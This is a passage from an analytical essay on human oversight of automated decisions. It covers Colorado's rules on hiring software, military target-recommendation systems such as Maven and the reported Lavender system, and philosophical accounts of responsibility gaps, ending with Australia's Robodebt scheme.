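The October draft left one way out, accepting a consistently applied hard cut-off as grounds for rebuttal. The August notice gave a minimum grade average as its example. That fits the bank's 40% rule, where the people who set the number made the decision. Crenshaw wanted the Department to go further and exempt every tool that applies pre-set criteria or "if-then" rules from the Act. That could also exempt a rule like "reject anyone who scores below 70", where people choose the 70 but a trained model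 produces the scores. An exemption for threshold tools would need to distinguish the cut-off from the scores it is applied to.

### Software that only summarises

Colorado's statute excludes summarising tools in two places. Its definition of the technology leaves out tools that people use only for tasks such as summarising, translating or drafting, where the result goes to "human review of administrative processing". Its definition of a consequential decision leaves out the use of software to summarise or present information for human review, if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome.

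The word "of" in "human review of administrative processing" may narrow the first exclusion to clerical work. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's paraphrase replaces "of" with "or", which would make the exclusion much wider. Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers* (2026) keeps the "of" but says the exclusion probably covers software that takes notes at job interviews.

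The August notice defined an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summary that calls an applicant "solid but unremarkable" would therefore count as one, while a summary that states her job titles and dates would not. But a purely factual summary can also change who gets hired, for example by reporting a two-year career break and omitting the reason she gave. The experiment by Alessa and colleagues with product reviews suggests that the exclusion covers output that can shift choices without any score.

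Some exclusion is still necessary, because otherwise the Act would cover every email program with a summary button. The Act also excludes calculators and ordinary spreadsheets, so it does not cover a manager who uses one to sort applicants by exam mark. A better rule for summaries might depend on whether the decision-maker also opened the originals. California comes closer to this, because its list of excluded tools does not mention summarisers, and a manager who reads only the summaries may not have reviewed the "other relevant information" that human involvement requires.

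### Other objections and the hold on enforcement

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, worried in July that "constraining" might cover a program that predicts a shift needs 40 workers without saying which ones. The August draft addressed this by limiting the presumption to outputs that pertain to the individual. CCIA also asked the Department to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act wherever a human keeps full authority to decide. The Department did not adopt this proposal, which would have restored the formal criterion, under which who decided is determined by the organisation chart.

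Business groups also wanted more time. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked for enforcement to start in 2028 and argued that several provisions exceed the Department's powers. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication. He also objected that the rules on human review were too prescriptive because, he said, the statute requires only a trained reviewer who can override the decision. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output.

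Civil-society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. The Act leaves some large gaps. It generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The Department's October cover letter says the Act also doesn't apply to state and local governments, even though the Act's list of covered areas includes public benefits. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and businesses get 60 days to correct a violation.

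The rules are not yet enforceable. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General must first issue a formal opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an order blocking it. Under an existing court order, the Attorney General can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. How the presumption works in practice will remain unknown until then.

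### The vacancy under each law

The breadth of each test makes more sense given its consequences. Article 22 prohibits a solely automated decision unless an exception applies, so a broad reading of "solely" would ban many ordinary practices. Colorado lets employers keep using the software, but they must tell applicants beforehand, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer corrections and a human review. The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in that review. An employer that refuses the review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, according to a National Law Review article (2026).

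These lighter duties make it easier to justify a test that includes careful managers, and they give employers less reason to stage a human review to escape the law. The August draft includes a model rejection letter informing a candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. New York's weighting rule would not have covered that employer.

The table's last column describes a smaller vacancy, with ten applicants. The software writes summaries without scoring anyone, and the manager reads only the summaries. "Covered" means the software's role is enough to trigger the law's duties or prohibitions.

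| Test | Manager clicks after two seconds | Manager reads ten files and interviews | The 190 below the cut-off | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, regulators' guidance | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if each rejection is a decision | Probably not covered |
| GDPR Article 22, SCHUFA judgment | Covered; the vendor's score is a decision | Depends on how strongly she drew on the score | Covered | Unsettled |
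| UK 2025 Act | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if she understands the scores | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
| New York City | Covered | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion | Covered | Not covered, unless a summary labels or recommends |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt if only preparatory and without profiling |
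| Colorado (enforcement on hold) | Covered | Presumed covered; she can probably rebut | Presumed covered, with no review to rebut it | Not covered, unless a summary draws conclusions |

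## Target recommendations and human control in war

Few of those laws apply to armies. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Military rules mostly separate weapons from everything else, and software that recommends what to bomb is not classed as a weapon, so fewer rules apply to it.

### From sensor data to an approved target

Targeting software usually starts by detecting objects. A vision model scores parts of a drone video or satellite image by how closely they resemble things it learned to find, such as missile launchers, and marks the parts that score above a threshold. Nearly everything in view is harmless, so even a good detector can produce a list with many false targets. For example, if an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, a detector that marks 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles will make 90 correct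 marks and 99 wrong ones. More than half the list is wrong, although the detector misjudges only about 1 vehicle in 100.

Combining sources can improve the list. If intercepted radio traffic points to 80% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles, keeping only vehicles with both kinds of evidence leaves 72 launchers and about 2 mistakes. This works only if the sources fail independently. A decoy that looks and transmits like a launcher would pass both checks.

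Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such a list might lead to a strike. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social media posts about troop movements. It proposes a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with bombs. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The bomb still available has a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander who authorises the strike and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

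These three people have a real choice and might well refuse. But the software supplied the civilian estimate, the list of available aircraft and the evidence that the target is valid. Sending a drone for another look is an option only if the software lists it or someone thinks of it.

### Weapons policy and the software beside it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Pentagon's 2012 policy, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The current version of that policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and data sources that the relevant staff can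 audit.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval but must meet the other requirements. Software that only recommends targets is exempt from all of these requirements because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

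The same recommendation can therefore come under different rules depending on where it appears. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators fired. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training taught them to trust the software. Under today's directive, the Patriot's software would have to meet the testing and interface requirements because it is part of a weapon, but a separate program that gave the same wrong answer on an analyst's laptop would not.

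The rationale for the exclusion is that the directive aims to prevent unintended engagements, and software that can't fire a weapon can't fire one by accident. A rule covering every program that informs a strike would also cover maps and email. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes instead to treat the software behind the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The existing categories already depend partly on how armies choose to use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that armies field some weapons capable of autonomous operation as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy.

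On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, and there appears to be no public report of a new version. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine that spring without announcing it. The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to add decision support to the directive. In a letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases that result from targeting recommendations.

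A Senate committee proposed going further in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. It also tries to clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in mid-2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

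### What is known about Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines detections with other intelligence for commanders. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that vision software had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. She said a person checked every step that involved AI. In a separate trial, the command tested software that suggested weapons and an order of attack, and she said it often did worse than human planners. Nobody outside the command has published a check of these official statements.

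The evidence on 2026 is thinner. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the Pentagon has used AI decision support in its operations in Iran, and that Maven "reportedly" includes Anthropic's language model Claude. A Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also reports that Anthropic's tools were used in those operations. Neither account identifies a strike that rested on a Maven recommendation. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But that statement could still be true if software produced a ranked list that determined which targets a commander considered.

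During the same war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. In its story, Bloomberg doesn't claim that AI chose the target, so the strike is evidence against targeting software only if investigators find that the software's recommendation contributed to it.

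The revised targeting doctrine, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, describes today's systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With the second kind of system, a strike would go ahead unless an officer objected in time, whereas with the first, nothing happens until an officer acts. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

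### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations concern the Israeli army in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They come from the Israeli–Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which interviewed serving and former officers anonymously. According to their reports, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) bases much of its argument on these reports. The army replied to the Lavender allegations in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024.

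| Claim | Who made it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel recommends targets to human analysts | The army, on its website in 2023 | Confirmed |
| Output of targets in Gaza rose from 50 a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, in a 2023 interview | Not disputed |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Anonymous officers | Denied that it uses AI to identify militants; described a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
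| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male | An anonymous officer | Said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | Anonymous officers | Gave no error rate |
| Commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Anonymous officers | Denied; said it assesses each strike individually |

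Amoroso and colleagues combine these claims into one account, in which Gospel's productivity put pressure on reviewers, who then approved targets in 20 seconds. But the 20-second figure is about Lavender, and output had already begun to jump before the war. The pressure they describe does appear in the reporting on Gospel, in which an officer said staff were judged "according to how many targets we manage to generate".

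The army's reply and the officers' accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The army could have required analysts to examine each target, and officers could have ignored that rule under pressure, much as Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening files. Calling Lavender a database doesn't show whether officers treated its entries as targets, which is the important question. Six intelligence officers described the system to +972, so the account is unlikely to be invented, but because they are anonymous, outsiders can't check the reported 20 seconds per target or 10% error rate against any log.

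### Points of interest in Ukraine

Ukraine's use of such software is better known and less disputed. Its defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers program, which searches live video, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian military equipment a week. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Both claims come from sources with a reason to impress, and neither shows how many detections led to a strike.

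The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers in Germany had passed the locations of Russian forces to Ukrainian commanders, but called them "points of interest", not targets. An official explained that this allowed anyone asked whether they had passed on a target to truthfully answer no. The Ukrainians kept the formal power to fire. The label did not change what the information was for, and the same would apply to a program that "cues" or "suggests" targets instead of nominating them.

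### Two conditions for human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that humans should have enough information, time and power over a system for its results to be attributable to them. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into debates on autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments have adopted it unevenly. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

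*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines meaningful human control more exactly through two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A missile that follows a truck even after the truck parks beside an ambulance fails this condition because the ambulance should affect what the missile does but doesn't. The tracing condition requires that the system's results trace back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

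Neither condition requires a human to give final approval. The person who meets the tracing condition might have set the rules of use months earlier, and a system can respond to the right reasons without anyone monitoring it. By the same logic, a human's final approval doesn't guarantee control.

### Testing a 20-second approval

The tracking condition depends on which facts could have stopped a strike. If the allegation about Lavender is accurate, the officer checked only the target's sex, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But +972's sources said the software also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had used a phone that once belonged to one. A man in any of these groups would pass the check, so in a seeded-error test the officer would catch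 every woman planted on the list but none of the planted men.

But the condition applies to the whole system, including the software, which also responds to facts. If 90% of the people it marked were militants, it was tracking something relevant, and quickly approving an even more accurate list might satisfy the condition well. A careful officer with poor intelligence might track the facts less well. Quick approval does more damage when relevant facts arrive late or never reach the software, as when a displaced family moves in upstairs. The sources told +972 that the army sometimes bombed a house after the intended target had left, because nobody had checked at the time.

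The tracing condition is hard to meet through the approving officer, who may know that about one name in ten is wrong but has no idea which, and so can hardly answer for a particular strike. According to the same sources, however, the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% were right. Whoever gave that approval knew the error rate and accepted it. If the account is true, the results trace back to that person, and the officer's 20-second check adds almost nothing.

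This shows a limit of the two conditions. If commanders accept 15 dead civilians for one junior militant, software that applies the figure tracks their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only *moral* reasons count, and that the commanders' reason isn't a moral one. But then the condition tests whether a strike was justified as well as whether anyone controlled it, so people who disagree about the war will also disagree about whether anyone controlled the strike.

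### Extending control to recommendations

Amoroso and colleagues want to apply meaningful human control to decision support as well as to weapons. They see three roles for humans: catching the system's failures, being answerable for results, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision. They argue that the first role is still needed where a human must approve every recommendation, because time pressure, overload and orders from above can turn approval into a "procedural façade of control".

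One proposal for decision-support systems adapts a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross set for autonomous weapons in 2021. Under the adapted requirement, decision-makers must be able to judge whether the system has interpreted its sensor data correctly, form considered views on its recommendations, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. To make this possible, the proposal includes interfaces that slow down the gravest decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities from design to use, and training that teaches scepticism about the system. These measures would go into a treaty or, failing that, into national military manuals.

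Their distinction between two kinds of time pressure is useful. Someone responding to an incoming missile is short of time whatever the army does, but an officer with a queue of recommended targets is short of time because the army chose the size of the queue and the number of reviewers. At 100 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours, or seven officers working eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, reviewing the 37,000 people whom Lavender allegedly marked would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 officers. Half an hour may not be enough to judge whether someone is a militant, but these figures suggest that the army could have spent many times longer than 20 seconds on each review.

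The proposal's weakness is that it addresses only what people are able to do. A reviewer with time, training and a good interface can still defer to the system. A seeded-error test would strengthen the proposal. An army could run one during exercises by planting false targets in the review queue, but few commanders would accept the risk of doing so in live operations.

Amoroso and colleagues also draw a stronger legal conclusion than their evidence supports. They argue that an error rate of about 10% makes it virtually certain that an army will hit impermissible targets, and that accepting this breaks the rules protecting civilians. But any army that carries out thousands of strikes can predict that some will be mistakes, with or without software. A better legal question is whether the army could have checked more carefully, and on the reported facts it could have.

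### Accuracy and time

Supporters of targeting software argue that it reduces mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that connecting databases and adding more AI could help. For example, an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps might flag an anomaly for a person to review. Such a check could help in a case like Minab, where a school stood beside a naval base, if the school was on the map. Unlike a ranked list, it would give the officer a reason to stop and look. Reviewers might come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance, but they would have more information than they do now.

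People have recommended many bad targets without AI, but Amoroso and colleagues compare Lavender with an ideal reviewer instead of with the analysts it replaced. A fair comparison needs error rates for both Lavender and human analysts, from the same war and under the same rules, and no army has published them. The only figure in the Israeli case, Lavender's reported 10% error rate, doesn't show whether human analysts would have marked fewer wrong people.

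The argument that software gives commanders more time fits the evidence less well. Software that finds targets faster saves time, but commanders choose how to use that time. In the revised American doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with about 20 people, the output of an earlier targeting unit of some 2,000. The corps aimed to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. For 20 people, that would be 50 decisions an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision. If the officers are right, the time saved in Gaza also went into more targets. Amoroso and colleagues raise a similar doubt about nuclear early warning, where verifying an alert could use up the minutes that software saves.

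Speed has military value, and the case for it is strongest in situations like those in Ukraine. A rocket launcher there may move minutes after firing, so a slow decision means no strike and probably another salvo. Most targets are vehicles on a front line with few civilians nearby, and a wrong detection often wastes only a shell or a drone. Lavender's alleged targets were people, and many were at home with their families. A 72-second review might be adequate for the vehicles but indefensible for the people, so a single rule about review time would fit neither well.

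### Control at design or at approval

Some people argue that control belongs with those who build and configure the system, because they have the time, test results and view of the whole that the approving officer lacks. They choose what the software counts as a target, how much confidence it requires and where commanders may use it. The White House memorandum lends some support to this view by defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed, which doesn't require a person to look at each target. Douer and Meyer's calculations from the student experiments also lend it some support, since a person reviewing a system that performs much better than they do can contribute little to each decision.

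Reporting on Gaza supports the argument that early choices matter. One of +972's sources, who worked with the data scientists behind Lavender, said they had included civil defence workers among the examples of militants in its training data. Other sources said the number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Both choices could affect thousands of people, and an officer who had 20 seconds to review a target could not undo them.

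However, design is a good place for control only if somebody exercises it there, and the American record is poor. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all 300. But the unit that helps teach the principles had filled only 3 of its 10 posts, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut its operational testing office by two thirds.

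Designers can require the software to check for schools, but they also can't know on the day of a strike that a family has just moved into a building. An officer who phones a local source might. This makes the officer's role in final approval narrower than usual. The officer needs time to look for recent facts that the software can't have, and the power to stop the strike on finding one, but doesn't need to redo the software's analysis.

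### Whether the commander's duty is enough

Military lawyers often argue that the law of war already covers AI target recommendations. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that targets are not civilians, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties don't depend on the technology, so an officer who relies on a bad recommendation has to meet the same standard as one who relies on a bad informant. Amoroso and colleagues partly agree, holding that existing law already requires meaningful human control over decision support.

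The difficulty is the word "feasible". Most states take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer with 20 seconds and a long queue may be right to say that nothing more was possible. The lawyers can answer that Article 57 also binds planners, so a commander who sets a pace that rules out checking has already failed to do what was feasible. That seems right, and it makes the existing duty stronger than critics of targeting software tend to acknowledge. If the allegations about Lavender are true, the existing rules were enough to condemn what happened.

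But the duty gives civilians little protection if outsiders can't check whether it was met. To judge whether a commander did everything feasible, an investigator needs to know what the software recommended, what confidence level it gave, what the officer opened and how long the review took. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to log the reasoning behind each recommendation and name one person as accountable for each engagement, and the Senate draft's records would serve a similar purpose. The army that carried out the strike would still hold those records. In the Gaza case, public information about review times comes from officers who chose to talk to journalists.

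## Who is responsible when a human only confirmed the output

Even complete logs would not settle who should answer for a wrong strike. They might show that the software misidentified a target, that an officer approved it in 20 seconds and that a general had set the pace, and each person could still blame another. An accountability gap is a harm or breach that nobody answers for, either because blaming anyone would be unfair or because nobody has the practical means to hold the responsible person to account. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first kind, which they call a responsibility gap.

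### The argument that nobody is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator what a machine will do, so an operator who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that keep learning while in use complicate this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

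In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander's orders influence the weapon but don't determine what it does. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to blame.

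Together the two papers give this argument:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The people who build, buy and operate a learning system can't control or foresee its particular outputs.
3. The system can't bear responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for those outputs.

Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap they create.

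Matthias and Sparrow both doubt that approving a decision-support system's output before anything happens makes a person responsible for the result. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He rejects the idea that an expert should check each diagnosis, since a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need the software. Sparrow considers a fighter pilot whose display already marks aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the marks are wrong. The pilot can refuse to fire but can't tell a wrong mark from a right one. The developer may know how often the marks are wrong but has no control over this shot. Nobody therefore has enough control and foresight together to be held responsible.

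### Weak points in the argument

Step 1 requires too much foresight. A gunner can't foresee which shell will land off target, yet Sparrow agrees that whoever orders the barrage is responsible for it, because they took the risk. An employer who knows that a filter rejects one good applicant in 20 takes a similar risk. Matthias objects that an error rate is no guarantee against errors, but people rarely have a guarantee when they take responsibility. Sparrow's reply to the shell comparison is that a shell doesn't choose its target. This difference matters somewhat for a weapon that acts alone, but much less for a recommendation that a person can refuse.

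Matthias also treats moral blame and legal liability together, although the law often separates them. For example, an employer usually has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Step 2 fits systems that keep learning while in use, like the lifts, but many decision-support models don't. The vendor trains a model, fixes its parameters and supplies the same version until the next update, so both vendor and employer can test that version before relying on it. They can't predict every output, especially from a language model, but they can find out whether the model marks down applicants with career breaks.

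*The Start Button Problem* (2025) rejects step 2, arguing that humans remain in control because nothing would have happened if nobody had started the system. This argument is too broad. Somebody always starts the software, so there would always be someone to blame, however little they could have known. Where a person approves each output, the same reasoning would make the reviewer responsible even if they had only 20 seconds to check it.

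A reviewer's ignorance of an error isn't always an excuse. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the files. They couldn't have known which denials were wrong, but they knew they hadn't looked. If they were free to slow down, they are to blame for signing without checking. If the company would have replaced them for slowing down, more of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

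Finally, step 4 doesn't follow just because no individual had full control. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members. It may also be acceptable for some harms to have no culprit. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these gaps are tolerable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI.

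### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this mistake after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water in one critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

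The operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left the reading off the display, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Workers had also left some backup valves closed after a test, under a procedure that saved the managers time and money.

Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage, and the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported systemic problems as well as human failures. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The harm had come to light slowly, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they were visibly at the controls.

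A person supervising an automated system can face criminal charges when it fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's automatic braking was disabled. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

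Reviewers in decision-support systems can easily be treated the same way, because the log has their names beside every case, while the people who chose the cut-off may not appear in it at all.

### What a signature leaves missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four types. Suppose the hiring software misreads Applicant 60's two-year career break and scores her low, and the hiring manager approves a shortlist without her.

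A culpability gap arises when a decision harms someone but nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, the manager never saw the person's file, and the vendor couldn't have predicted the case. Without a culprit, the person is less likely to get compensation, and those involved have less reason to take care next time.

The moral accountability gap is the loss of people's ability to explain their actions to others. If Applicant 60 phones the manager to ask why she was turned down, he may not know. He may not even be able to say what he contributed to the decision. Blaming him wouldn't give her an explanation.

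Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a parliament, court or other forum that can question them and impose consequences. If the employer is a city council, much of the discretion has moved from its managers to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite reports of contractors on American welfare systems who couldn't or wouldn't say why their software had failed.

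The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the skill, motivation or freedom to act on it. The manager may assume that the vendor handles fairness, while the vendor assumes that the manager will catch mistakes. Requiring a signature can widen this gap by giving each of them another reason to think someone else is checking.

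### Dividing responsibility without losing it

Several people can each be responsible for an outcome, and their shares needn't add up to one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's act made the difference. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter still has some responsibility, but only to a degree of 1/6.

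Now suppose Applicant 60 failed for two reasons. The vendor's model scored her too low, and the manager who configured the software had added a rule excluding career breaks of over 18 months. Either reason alone was enough to exclude her. The hiring manager could have opened the full list and put her back, but approved the shortlist unchanged.

Neither correcting the score nor dropping the rule would have helped her on its own, so the vendor and the configuring manager each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The approver has a degree of 1 because putting her back would have been enough. On this measure, the person who knew least is the most responsible, which is another example of the crumple zone.

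Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, corrects for this. It is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected beforehand, given what they thought possible and how likely they thought it. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

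In the vacancy example, suppose the vendor's tests showed that the model wrongly marks down 60% of qualified applicants with long career breaks. The configuring manager knows that the rule excludes all of them. Neither the vendor nor the manager knows about the other's mistake or expects the approver to check the discarded applications. The approver thinks there is a 2% chance that any of them came from a qualified applicant.

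| Person | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Configuring manager | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Approver | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

Chockler and Halpern allow for judging people by what they should have known. If the employer had warned the approver that 60% of discarded piles contained someone qualified, the approver's degree of blame would rise to 0.6.

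The way an organisation arranges its approvals affects each approver's degree of responsibility. When a committee approves shortlists by majority, each member's degree can be lower, as in an 11–0 vote. If every member has a veto, each has a degree of 1 however large the committee is.

These degrees of responsibility shouldn't be used to set damages. By design, the definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, and they can miss how much influence somebody had. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter with one vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even beside a voter with 1,000, if the larger voter could have split the votes evenly. The measures do suit single decisions, whereas Douer and Meyer's human share is an average over many decisions.

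### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used "income averaging" to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients. Software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. The scheme used no machine learning, but it became a major accountability failure in automated government.

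Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the next six. She correctly reported $2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing afterwards. Averaging her income over the year gave $1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and the department demanded money back.

According to The New Daily (2023), the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people through its Robodebt scheme before the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. A $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The error was foreseeable, because dividing a person's annual income by 26 does not show what they earned in each fortnight. BTW Media points out that the error predated the software, which repeated it, so rules against opaque AI would not have prevented it.

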